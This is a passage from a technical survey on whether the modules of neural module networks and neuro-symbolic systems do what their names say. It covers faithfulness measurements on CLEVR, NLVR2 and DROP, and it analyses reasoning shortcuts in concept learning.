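Here `wₘ⁽ᵗ⁾` is the weight of module m at step t, and `Aₘ⁽ᵗ⁾` is the network's memory after running that module. The memory is a stack of attention maps. Each module removes the maps it needs from the top and puts its result back, so a module that compares two things removes the top two maps. Weighting the modules in this way is called a soft layout. Because the weights are continuous, the layout can be trained the same way as the modules, without REINFORCE. On CLEVR, Stack-NMN reached 93.0% accuracy when trained on answers alone, compared with 69.0% for the 2017 network.

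By the end of training, the controller typically gave more than 98% of the weight to one module at each step, so the layout was nearly an ordinary program. But when Hu and colleagues kept only the highest-weighted module at each step, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.0%. The pictures they showed to people named only that module.

Two studies compared Stack-NMN with MAC, a network that also works in steps and produces attention maps over the image and the question, but has no separate modules. In the first, crowdworkers saw 200 examples from each network and rated how clearly they could understand the steps, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In the second, crowdworkers saw the steps without the final answer and guessed whether the network had got the question right. The network's answer was right in half of the 200 examples, so random guessing would score 50%.

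| Network | Clarity | Correct guesses, with 95% interval | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN trained with expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Stack-NMN trained on answers alone | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

The difference in clarity is large, but part of it may come from the display, because Stack-NMN's steps had names like "find" and MAC's did not. MAC also always used 12 steps, more than Stack-NMN's average, so people had more to follow.

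The second study is much less conclusive. The best result, 62.5%, is 125 correct guesses out of 200, compared with 113 for MAC. The 6-point difference has a 95% interval of nearly 10 points either way, so it could easily be chance. The version of Stack-NMN with the clearest steps had the lowest score, and its interval includes 50%. Hu and colleagues suspect that it had learned to imitate the expert layouts, and that such a layout "may not actually be how it is solving the problem". This would be a serious problem because the layout is supposed to explain how the network reasons, but the gap between the two versions of Stack-NMN could also be chance.

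It is also unclear whether 50% is the right baseline, because people can often guess which questions will be hard without seeing any of the network's steps. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) asked crowdworkers to predict the failures of an ordinary network that answers questions about photographs. Without practice or explanations, they were right 62.7% of the time, compared with 58.3% for always guessing "correct". Practice on 50 examples, with immediate feedback, raised their score by 13 points. Attention maps made no statistically significant difference, with or without practice. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) reports a similar result, with 57.2% of predictions correct without attention maps and 56.9% with them. One reason is that a map can mark the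 relevant part of the image even when the answer is wrong. The Stack-NMN study would have needed a group that saw only the image and the question to establish how much the displayed steps helped.

Even perfect results in both studies would not establish that the modules do what their names describe, because neither study compares a module's output with the correct output. For example, when `find[dogs]` marks only the black dogs in the photograph of two black dogs and a brown one, a crowdworker sees a step called "find", the word "dogs" and boxes around two dogs, and may well rate the step as clear. The network's final answer, False, is right, so a crowdworker who predicts success is also right. Both scores go up even though `find[dogs]` has missed a dog. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the clarity ratings measure plausibility. The predictions measure whether the display helps people anticipate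 the network's successes and failures.

### From images to text

*Self-Assembling Modular Networks for Interpretable Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) applied soft layouts to questions that require facts from two documents. One example asks what government position was held by the woman who portrayed Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The `Find` module should locate Shirley Temple in one document, and `Relocate` should then find the position she held in the other. `Compare` takes the results of earlier modules for comparison questions, such as whether two people have the same nationality.

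Part of their evidence is a set of pictures showing which words of the question each step used. They chose these at random from the first ten development questions, which is fairer than picking the best ones. They also compared the network's layouts with those an expert would choose. The layouts matched for up to 99.9% of questions answered through a linking entity, such as Shirley Temple, and for 68.6% of yes-or-no comparison questions. With word vectors from BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, the yes-or-no figure rose to 96.9%.

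A matching layout means that the controller chose modules with the expected names in the expected order. All the questions with a linking entity have the same expert layout, `Find` followed by `Relocate`, so the controller only has to recognise the type of question to match it. The layout score would be the same if `Find` located the wrong person every time. Jiang and Bansal had a separate reason to expect `Find` to locate the right person, because in addition to training the model on answers, they trained the first `Find` to mark the linking entity, which they identified in the training documents with a simple rule. Without this extra training, the share of test answers that were exactly right fell from 49.6% to 45.9%.

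## Do the modules do what their names say?

The direct way to find out is to label the correct output of every module and compare it with the actual output. Mascharka and colleagues did this for one type of module on computer-rendered scenes, where the rendering software records where every object is. Subramanian and colleagues later did it for photographs and written passages, which had to be labeled by hand. They measured how closely each module's output matches what a person would expect from its name, which they call module-wise faithfulness.

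### Labels for every step

The photographs come from NLVR2, a successor to NLVR in which each sentence is a true or false description of a pair of photographs. Subramanian and colleagues gave the network gold programs in both training and testing, rather than using a parser. They made these programs, about 26,000 for training and 5,800 for development, from step-by-step descriptions written by crowdworkers. The programs also specify which words of the sentence each module should attend to, so a poor choice of words is unlikely to explain a module's errors.

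Experts then drew the correct boxes for every `find`, `filter`, `with-relation` and `relocate` module in 536 development examples. `relocate` moves from one object to another, such as from a dog to its tongue, and `with-relation` keeps the objects that are related to others in a given way, such as dogs with their tongues out.

The text questions come from DROP, a dataset of questions about passages on football games and historical events. Here the network has its own parser, and 4,000 of the training questions in the main experiments came with programs. For the faithfulness test, Subramanian and colleagues again supplied gold programs, for 215 development questions, and marked the words in the passage that each module should select.

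### Modules that work on text

Most of the text modules come from Gupta, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text*. Their program for "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?" is

`relocate(find-max-num(filter(find())))`

`find` should mark every field goal in the passage, `filter` should keep those from the second quarter, `find-max-num` should keep the longest, and `relocate` should move from that goal to the player who kicked it. Each of these modules outputs an attention map over the passage's words, with weights that sum to 1.

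`find-max-num` therefore has to pick out a maximum from a set of weights. It uses another module, `find-num`, to link each marked phrase to a number in the passage, which gives a probability for each number. It then imagines drawing three numbers at random and computes the chance that each one is the largest drawn:

`p(Nⱼ is the largest) = p(x ≤ Nⱼ)³ − p(x ≤ Nⱼ₋₁)³`

Here N₁, N₂ and so on are the numbers in increasing order. Suppose the second quarter had field goals of 22, 38 and 49 yards, and `find` and `filter` correctly give each a third of the weight. `find-max-num` then gives the 49-yard goal a weight of 1 − (2/3)³, or 0.70, the 38-yard goal 0.26 and the 22-yard goal 0.04. If `find` had marked only the 49-yard goal, that goal would get all the weight. Training on answers therefore slightly favours a `find` that selects only the longest goal, even though `find-max-num` then has nothing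 left to select.

Gupta and colleagues had a different problem to solve first. Modules that look up a detail, such as `find-num` and `relocate`, often put a lot of weight on words far from the phrase they started from. An auxiliary loss, which is an extra term in the training objective, discourages this. For `find-num` it is

`H = − Σᵢ log Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ, where the inner sum covers the numbers within 10 words of word i`

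Aᵢⱼ is the weight the module gives to number j when it starts from word i. If 0.2 of the weight from "goal" falls on numbers within ten words, that word adds 1.61 to the loss, and if 0.9 does, it adds 0.11. The loss needs no labels because it relies on a rule of thumb about how people write, but it doesn't specify which nearby number is right.

With a small text encoder, the auxiliary loss raised DROP's answer score from 57.3 to 73.1. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for partly correct answers. With BERT, training failed without the auxiliary loss.

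### Two measures of faithfulness

In the image network, a standard detector proposes 36 boxes per photograph. A module selects a box if it gives that box a probability above 0.5. The selected box is correct if it overlaps enough with a box that the experts drew, meaning that the area the two boxes share is more than half of the area they cover together. Precision is again the share of selections that are correct, and recall the share of the labelled objects that the module found. The F1 score combines the two:

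`F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`

Suppose a photograph contains four dogs and `find[dogs]` selects three boxes, two on different dogs and one on a cushion. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.57. F1 is low when either precision or recall is low, so a module can't get a good score by selecting every box or by selecting only one box that is likely to be correct.

Subramanian and colleagues compute F1 for each example and then average over examples, so the average F1 can be far below the average precision and recall. For instance, `find` might select one of ten dogs and nothing else in one example, for a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. In another example, it might select 20 boxes, one of which contains the only dog, for a precision of 0.05 and a recall of 1. Average precision and recall are both above 0.5, but the F1 scores are 0.18 and 0.10, which average 0.14.

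For text, they measure an error instead, so lower is better:

`error = − Σ log(weight on the span)`

The sum has one term for each span, or stretch of words, that the module should have marked. If there is one correct span, the error is 0 when the module puts all its weight there, 0.69 when it puts half there, and 4.6 when it puts one hundredth there.

When several spans are correct, a module has to split its weight among them, so even a perfect module has an error above zero. If it gives a third to each of three field goals, the error is 3.3. A `find` that gives 0.98 to the longest goal and 0.01 to each of the others has an error of 9.2. The measure is useful for comparing networks on the same questions, but an error of 6.5, for example, doesn't correspond to any fixed share of correct outputs.

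### Results on photographs

| Network | Accuracy | F1, all modules | `find` | `filter` | `with-relation` | `relocate` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No modules (LXMERT) | 71.7% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Layer counter | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Sum counter | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Graph counter | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Graph counter, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
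| Graph counter, modules pretrained | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Graph counter, both remedies | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Best possible with the detector's boxes | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The module networks are built on top of LXMERT, a large pretrained network for sentences and images. The best possible score is below 1 because the experts could draw a box anywhere, while the modules were limited to the boxes the detector proposed.

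The network with the layer counter, the most flexible of the three, was almost as accurate as LXMERT, but its modules had an average F1 of only 0.11. When Subramanian and colleagues pooled the boxes from all examples instead of averaging, the modules' precision was 0.069, so about 93% of the boxes they selected were wrong. The network's accuracy of 71.2% is modest for true-or-false sentences, where guessing gets about half right, but it could hardly have reached even that with modules this poor if it relied on them to do what their names describe.

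With both remedies, F1 rose to 0.47, and accuracy was 2.5 points lower than with the layer counter. The F1 improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but 0.47 is about half of the best possible score.

### A counter that can see the photograph

The counter matters so much because every program for these sentences ends in a count or in a test based on one. The layer counter multiplies each box's image features by the box's probability, adds up the results and passes the total through a small neural network that outputs a number. LXMERT has already combined each box's features with information from the other boxes and the sentence, so the features may reveal how many dogs there are whichever boxes `find` selects. In one example, the `find` probabilities were meaningless for most boxes, yet the counter gave the correct answer, three.

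The counter's formula makes this more likely because it rescales the values between the counter's two layers to a standard size. If `find` doubled all its probabilities, the rescaling would remove most of the difference. The counter therefore has to get the number mainly from the content of the features rather than from the total probability `find` assigns.

The sum counter, the simple `count` from the dogs example, has no learned weights, so training can correct a wrong count only by changing the outputs of earlier modules. Their F1 rose from 0.11 to 0.28. The sum counter also counts two overlapping boxes on one dog as two dogs, and twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one dog. These errors probably explain much of the fall in accuracy.

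The graph counter corrects these faults with fewer than 300 learned weights and no access to image features. It treats the boxes as nodes in a graph and learns to merge those that overlap and ignore those with low probability. It recovered 1.2 points of accuracy at the same F1. Neither counter brought F1 close to 0.89, because a correct total doesn't determine which boxes should be counted.

### Missing steps and a catch-all step

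Subramanian and colleagues varied the set of modules on DROP. The last three columns of the table give the errors of individual modules, with `find-num` and `find-date` averaged together.

| Network | Answer score | Error, all modules | `find` | `filter` | `find-num`, `find-date` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programs in training, with catch-all module | 63.5 | 9.5 | 13.3 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| No programs in training, without catch-all module | 60.8 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
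| Some programs in training | 65.3 | 11.2 | 13.7 | 16.9 | 13.0 |
| Some programs, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 11.1 | 10.6 |
| Some programs, module outputs supervised | 65.7 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 10.7 | 7.6 |

The catch-all module, `extract-answer`, predicts an answer directly from BERT's word vectors. It is useful for questions that the other modules can't express, but whenever the parser uses it, the other modules get no training from that question. It also harms them by training BERT, whose output they all use, to do the reasoning internally. Removing `extract-answer` lowered the error from 9.5 to 6.9, but it also lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8.

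Leaving out the catch-all module is also risky. Gupta and colleagues tried training on questions outside the scope of their modules, such as "Which quarterback threw the most touchdown passes?", which requires a separate count for each player. The modules learned to attempt these questions anyway, which made them worse at their intended steps. The researchers therefore used only about a quarter of DROP. In the comparison by Subramanian and colleagues, however, including the module did more harm than leaving it out.

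A similar problem arises when a program lacks a step that the question needs. Without `find-max-num`, the program `find-max-num(find[touchdown])` becomes `find[touchdown]`, and `find` has to select the longest touchdown by itself. Subramanian and colleagues trained a network without the sorting and comparison modules. In the one result they show, from a passage about a Washington Redskins game, `find[touchdown run]` missed a 2-yard touchdown.

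It is unclear how much damage this did overall, because their text and table seem to differ. They write that faithfulness "deteriorates significantly to 8.4". That is worse than 6.5, the error of the network with supervised module outputs, but better than 11.2, the error without that supervision. Presumably they removed the sorting modules from the supervised network, which would mean the removal made the remaining modules less faithful. But the table doesn't label the row that way, and if the row belongs with 11.2, the removal had the opposite effect. The answer score falls in both comparisons, so it doesn't show which one is right.

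The table also suggests that teaching a parser correct programs doesn't by itself produce correct modules. The network trained with some programs but no module supervision had the largest error of the five, although its answer score was the second highest.

### Word vectors that carry the whole sentence

The context in a word's vector can mislead a module that attends to only that word. In one NLVR2 example, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in the photograph. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the vector for "llamas" also carried information from the word "eating", so `find` was in effect searching for llamas that were eating, and there were none.

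To fix this, they hid the words that a module was not supposed to attend to and had LXMERT compute its vectors from the rest. `find[llamas]` then selected the llamas. Average recall rose from 0.39 to 0.51 and precision fell from 0.37 to 0.29, as one would expect if modules had been leaving out objects that didn't fit the rest of the sentence. F1 rose by 0.05, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Some of the hidden context was probably legitimately useful, since "bat" alone could mean an animal or sports equipment.

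*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) supports the diagnosis with a mathematical analysis. It concludes that a module fails to specialise if it receives any information from outside its own part of the task.

### Training the steps directly

The other remedy is to train on labels for some intermediate outputs. For photographs, Subramanian and colleagues took these labels from GQA, a set of questions about photographs whose objects people have already marked. They used only simple questions such as "Are there any red cars?", which need only `find` and `filter`. Training rewarded high probabilities for boxes that closely matched a labelled object and low probabilities for boxes that clearly did not. They then trained the network on NLVR2 from answers alone, as before.

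This pretraining raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.36 without reducing accuracy. Combined with hiding the other words, it raised F1 to 0.47, a larger gain than the two separate gains added together. `with-relation` also improved, although it had no labels of its own.

For text, a heuristic from Gupta and colleagues produced approximate labels. For a question like "how many yards was the longest touchdown?", it finds every "touchdown" in the passage and assumes that `find-num` should output the number closest to each one. With these labels, the overall error fell from 11.2 to 6.5 and the answer score rose from 65.3 to 65.7. The labels covered only numbers and dates, but the error of `find` also fell, from 13.7 to 7.6, presumably because `find-num` can hardly output the lengths of all the touchdowns unless `find` has marked all of them.

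Answer scores alone understate the value of these labels. In the original experiments by Gupta and colleagues, providing them for 5% of the training questions raised the answer score by about one point, from 76.3 to 77.4, and the paper describes their effect as small. Later work has used module labels to improve accuracy. *Meta Module Network for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2019) reports that accuracy on GQA rose steadily, up to a point, as training gave such labels more weight. *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023) gives modules the correct inputs early in training and gradually replaces them with the actual outputs of the preceding modules.

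Training can also improve modules without labels for their outputs. In *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021) pair questions about the same passage that share a step. For example, "What was the shortest field goal?" and "How many field goals were scored?" both require finding all the field goals, so they penalise differences between the two `find` outputs. They also construct extra questions, such as "What were the field goals?", and don't need answers for them. In a network trained without the penalty, `find` itself picked out the longest or shortest goal, even though the program contained another module for choosing it.

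On the labels from the 2020 study, the penalty reduced the overall error from 46.3 to 13.0, and the answer score rose from 70.3 to 73.5. (These totals appear to be on a different scale from the earlier ones, because the errors for `find` alone are similar.) A smaller experiment, limited to questions about the longest, the shortest and the number of things, shows which pairs were needed:

| Questions paired through a constructed question | Answer score on counting | Error |
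|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| Longest and shortest | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Longest and counting | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| All three | 58.8 | 25.9 |

If only questions about the longest goal and counting questions are paired, `find` could avoid the penalty by marking the longest goal for the constructed question as well, making its outputs consistent but wrong. Adding questions about the shortest goal makes this much harder, because the same output would have to work for both the longest-goal and shortest-goal questions.

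### What a mismatch with the labels proves

A module can score low because it is bad at recognising unusual things, even if it hasn't learned a different function. The best image network had an average F1 of 0.71 for `find[dogs]`, but 0.29 for barbells, 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. Other errors come from the labels. It is hard to draw a box around water or grass, and small objects are difficult too. The correct boxes for `relocate` cover 7% of the image on average, compared with 19% for `find`, which helps explain why the best possible score for `relocate` is only 0.75. Some gold programs also use `with-relation` where the sentence doesn't call for it.

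The size of the gap also depends on how the scores are computed. Subramanian and colleagues tried four ways:

| Scoring method | Layer counter | Graph counter, both remedies | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over examples | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| All boxes pooled | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Average over every use of a module | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Average over examples, without penalising near misses | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

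Averaging over every use treats the two photographs separately. This probably gives higher scores because many photographs contain nothing the module should select, so selecting nothing is correct. The layer counter scores worst under all four methods, but whether its modules seem almost entirely wrong depends on the method.

A more basic objection is that comparing a module's output with human labels doesn't directly measure faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. According to *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), they hold that faithfulness, unlike plausibility, can be evaluated without human judgement. A `find` module that misses a dog in the shadow scores lower even if the counter uses exactly what `find` returned. Conversely, `find` might match every label and score perfectly while a layer counter gets the number from the image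 features, in which case the displayed boxes would have had little to do with the answer.

The labels therefore measure whether the names are accurate. They can also provide evidence about function when everything else stays the same. The networks with the layer and graph counters used the same photographs, detector and labels, so rare objects and badly drawn boxes can't explain why one had more than twice the F1 of the other. To test whether the answer depends on an intermediate output, researchers have to change that output and see whether the answer changes. *FaithEyes* (2026) cites such an experiment on newer models that produce images as part of their reasoning, where corrupting those images barely changed the predictions.

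Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *AiR*, tracked the eye movements of 20 people answering 1,422 questions about GQA photographs. They scored how well the attention of these people and of several neural networks matched the objects relevant to each reasoning step. People attended more accurately than the networks, although they answered only about 78% of the questions correctly. The link between accurate attention and correct answers varied with the type of step, so attention to the right object may matter more for some modules than for others.

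### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent systems often build their programs from large pretrained models instead of small modules trained from scratch. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, fine-tuned such models on final answers alone and raised accuracy on NLVR2 from 73.6% to 81.2%. They inspected 100 examples from each dataset by hand and attributed most errors to the visual models rather than the programs. Because they were tracing the causes of wrong answers, they would not have detected right answers that came from wrong steps. Pretrained modules initially do roughly what their names describe, but the reported tests don't establish whether they continue to do so as they are trained on answers.

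Studies of models that use image tools do check the evidence behind correct answers. *CodeV* (2025) tests whether the region a model crops from an image contains the object in the question, and shows cases where the model answered correctly after cropping the wrong region. *DiffuseAgent-MI* (2026) reports that 27% of a baseline system's correct numerical answers on one benchmark cited the wrong region. Its method, which rewards faithful evidence as well as correct answers, reduced this to 6%.

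Cheng, Goel and Bilen (2025), in *Visually Interpretable Subtask Reasoning for Visual Question Answering*, come closest to scoring whole programs. They trained a single model to write out steps such as `select` and `relate`, with a box or an intermediate answer for each, using examples that a language model had generated from GQA's object labels. People checked about 300 outputs and found that the steps and intermediate results were right for 85.2% of the correct answers. In one failure, similar to the missing dog in the 2020 study, the model marked only one of two buses but still answered correctly. The 85.2% isn't comparable with an F1 score, and the model had been trained on labelled steps throughout. The model also writes both the steps and the answer, with no separate executor, so correct steps don't guarantee that it computed the answer from them.

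## Why do modules trained only on answers drift from their names?

Training on answers alone can't favour modules that match their names over other modules that produce the same answers. Such alternatives exist for many sets of questions, and we can derive some from a single question about dogs.

### Several ways to count black dogs

The question "How many black dogs are there?" becomes `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`. The answer is the number of things that are both black and dogs, and the two modules can divide the work of selecting them in several ways:

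| `find[dogs]` returns | `filter[black]` then | `count` receives |
|---|---|---|
| every dog | keeps the black ones | the black dogs |
| only the black dogs | changes nothing | the black dogs |
| every black thing | keeps the dogs | the black dogs |

All three pairs give the same count on every photograph, so they have the same training loss however many photographs the data contains. `find[dogs]` could return any set of boxes that includes all the black dogs, as long as `filter[black]` removed the rest. The top row is the intended solution only because it matches the modules' names. The pair in the middle row may even be easier to learn, because `find` selects the black dogs by itself and `filter` just passes on its input.

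Other questions that use the same `find[dogs]` can expose this collapsed pair. On the photograph of two black dogs and a brown one, the network would answer "How many dogs are there?" with 2 instead of 3. It would answer "How many brown dogs are there?" with 0 instead of 1, because `filter[brown]` would receive only black dogs. Training on these questions pushes `find[dogs]` back towards marking every dog, which is the effect Andreas and colleagues relied on.

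How strongly training discourages this collapse depends on how common questions about all dogs are. Suppose the intended modules give the right answer a probability of 0.90 on every question. The collapsed pair gives it 0.95 on questions about black dogs, because only one module can make a mistake, but 0.10 on questions about all dogs. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. The collapsed pair's loss is therefore lower by log(0.95/0.90), or 0.054, on each question about black dogs and higher by log(0.90/0.10), or 2.20, on each question about all dogs. Its average loss is lower whenever fewer than 2.4% of the questions are about all dogs.

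Even a large share of such questions won't help if the input to `find` carries information about the rest of the question. The vector for "dogs" may contain information about the word "black", just as the vector for "llamas" probably contained information about "eating". `find[dogs]` could then return only the black dogs when the question mentions black and every dog when it doesn't. Both counts would be right, so training would no longer penalize the module for this behavior.

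A different kind of question can still expose this module's error. To judge "All the dogs are black", the network compares the number of dogs with the number of black dogs. If `find[dogs]` returns only black dogs whenever it detects "black", the two counts are always equal and the network always answers True. To avoid this error without learning to find all the dogs, `find` would need to distinguish the sentence from "How many black dogs are there?" A word vector computed from the whole sentence may contain enough information to do that too.

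### Right on every label, wrong on every bit

Most research on this problem concerns a simpler neuro-symbolic design, in which a neural network detects named properties of the input, called concepts, and fixed logical rules derive the answer from them. Because the rules are fixed, no learned `filter` can compensate for a wrong `find`, but the network can still learn the wrong meanings for the concepts.

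The cleanest example uses pictures of two handwritten bits. The label is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose a network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

| True bits | True label | Bits the network reads | Label it derives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The network gets every label right even though it reads every bit wrong. The table covers every possible input, so more training examples of this task couldn't correct the network. If the label were the sum of the bits, a single picture of two zeros would expose the error, because the network would answer 2.

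### Counting the wrong solutions

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a distribution over concepts, given the input, that achieves the highest possible likelihood on the training labels but differs from the true distribution of the concepts. A shortcut is therefore an optimal solution to the training problem, and a better training algorithm wouldn't remove it.

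They also show how to count shortcuts. Let g be the true concepts in an input, such as the bits (0, 1), and let β be the rules, which turn concepts into a label. Let α be a mapping from the true concepts to the concepts the network reports. The number of shortcuts is

`Σ 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1`

The sum covers every mapping α the network can learn. The bracket is 1 if the mapping gives the right label for every combination of concepts in the training data, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 1 excludes the intended mapping, which maps each concept to itself. The count assumes that the input determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that the network reports the same concepts whenever the true concepts are the same.

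*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) applies this to XOR. A network that looks at both bits together can map each of the four true pairs to any of the four, giving 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings. A mapping gives the right labels if equal bits stay equal and different bits stay different. That leaves two choices for each pair, so 16 mappings work, and the 15 other than the correct one are shortcuts.

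If the network reads each bit separately, it has far fewer options. Each reader can copy its bit, flip it, always output 0 or always output 1, which makes 16 combinations for the two readers. Only two of these give the right labels. In one, both readers copy their bits, and in the other, which is the only remaining shortcut, both flip them.

If M combinations of concepts share a label, they multiply the number of working mappings by Mᴹ, which grows very quickly with M. For example, if a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, three of the four combinations of these concepts mean "stop", so there are 3³ or 27 working mappings, and 26 of them are shortcuts. One shortcut reports a red light whenever there is either a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports a pedestrian.

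That car would stop whenever it should. In the 2023 paper's example, an autonomous ambulance then reuses the same concepts with an extra rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency. It classifies the pedestrians in front of it as a red light and drives on.

### Exact rules with learned inputs

The rules in this example are correct, and a computer can apply them without error. They relate the symbols `pedestrian`, `red_light` and `stop` to one another, but they don't specify what has to be in the picture for `red_light` to be true, which the network has to learn. A formal proof that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true doesn't help either if `pedestrian` is false when someone is crossing the road.

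One solution is to train the concepts on labels. In *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) built NS-VQA, which first turns a picture into a table of objects. They trained the component that does this on 4,000 generated CLEVR images, with labels for each object's shape, size, colour, material and position. Ordinary Python code then runs the program on the table. Because the meaning of "red" comes from the labels, training on questions can't change it.

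Only the parser in NS-VQA learns from answers. The system answered 99.8% of CLEVR questions correctly when training started from 270 gold programs, and 74.4% when it started from 90. Like any semantic parser, the parser can still produce spurious programs. Yi and colleagues found that 88% of its programs were correct after training with 500 gold programs. They also found that the program generator of Johnson and colleagues recovered only about half of the programs after training with 9,000, and often wrote a long, wrong program that led to the right answer.

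DeepProbLog learns its concepts from answers. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, introduced it as a logic programming language in which neural networks supply the probabilities of some basic facts. In its best-known test, MNIST-Addition, the input is two pictures of handwritten digits and the only label is their sum. The probability of a label y for an input x is

`p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), where the sum covers every c from which the rules derive y`

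Here c is a combination of concepts, such as "the first digit is 1 and the second is 2". The formula has the same form and the same weakness as a semantic parser's sum over all the programs that return the right answer.

Suppose two pictures show a 1 and a 2, and the label is their sum, 3. The network gives the picture of the 1 a probability of 0.6 of being a 1 and 0.4 of being a 2. It gives the other picture 0.3 and 0.7. The correct reading, 1 and 2, has a probability of 0.42, and the reversed reading has 0.12, so training gives the correct reading 0.42/0.54, or 78%, of the credit. If the network had started with the opposite preference, the same exact logic would have given 78% to the reversed reading, because 2 + 1 is also 3. Other examples, such as two pictures of a 1 with the label 2, have to correct that mistake.

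Learning concepts from answers can work very well when the questions are varied enough. Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, trained a system on CLEVR questions and answers without gold programs or labels for the objects' properties, though its object detector was trained on labelled boxes. The system classified colours, shapes, materials and sizes with about 99% accuracy.

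Its design makes drift difficult. Each concept has one learned vector v, and the probability that an object is a cube depends on how similar the object's shape vector is to `v_cube`. This vector is the same in every question, so it can't change with the words around "cube". Training also starts with short questions about scenes of at most three objects, such as "What is the shape of the red object?" The answer is the name of a concept, so a system that confused cubes with spheres would get it wrong. The system was less accurate on spatial relations, which Mao and colleagues attribute to CLEVR having no questions that ask for them directly.

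They also tested several systems on simple questions like "How many red objects are there?" Their system scored 98.7%. Johnson and colleagues' network scored 90.6%, although it had scored 96.9% on CLEVR's much longer questions. High accuracy on complicated questions evidently doesn't guarantee that a network has learned each concept well enough to use it alone.

### When only one meaning fits

In the formula, the number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the training objective and the mappings that the network can learn. Changing any of them can remove shortcuts.

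The simplest condition is that each label follows from only one combination of concepts. With two bits, the label "twice the first bit plus the second" has a different value for each of the four combinations, so a network that gets every label right must also get every bit right. This condition is rare in practice because rules are usually meant to reduce many situations to a few decisions.

More varied data can have the same effect. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, use a task in which every training example is a picture of one of four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two fix the meanings of 0 and 1. But a network restricted to the concepts 0 to 4 can read the pictures of 2, 3 and 4 in three ways:

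| Picture of 2 | Picture of 3 | Picture of 4 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

One more kind of example, 2 + 2 = 4, would leave only the intended reading.

Some systems use one network to read each part of the input separately. For these systems, Wang and colleagues showed that a low error on labels forces a low error on concepts if repeating a concept k times always gives a different label from repeating any other concept k times (the 2026 introduction by Marconato and colleagues explains this result). Addition meets this condition because 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 have different sums, but XOR doesn't because two zeros and two ones have the same label.

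However, the guarantee is fairly weak. The concept error can be as large as a constant times the kth root of the label error, so with two digits and a constant of 1, a label error of 1% would allow a concept error of 10%. The root appears because the condition only guarantees a wrong label when the network misreads two copies of the same digit in the same way. If it misreads 10% of the copies independently, it misreads both copies in only 1% of pairs.

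*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) proves that deciding whether a task's rules are free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. Anyone can quickly check that a given wrong mapping satisfies all the rules, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that no such mapping exists. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, and finding the smallest repair is NP-hard.

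In one of the paper's examples, a network has four outputs, which should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require only that the first and last outputs add up to 3 and that the middle two do as well. Even if every output must have a different meaning, eight assignments satisfy the rules. The paper says that fixing the second output as 1 leaves four of these, but it leaves two, because the third output must then be 2 and the first and last can be 0 and 3 in either order.

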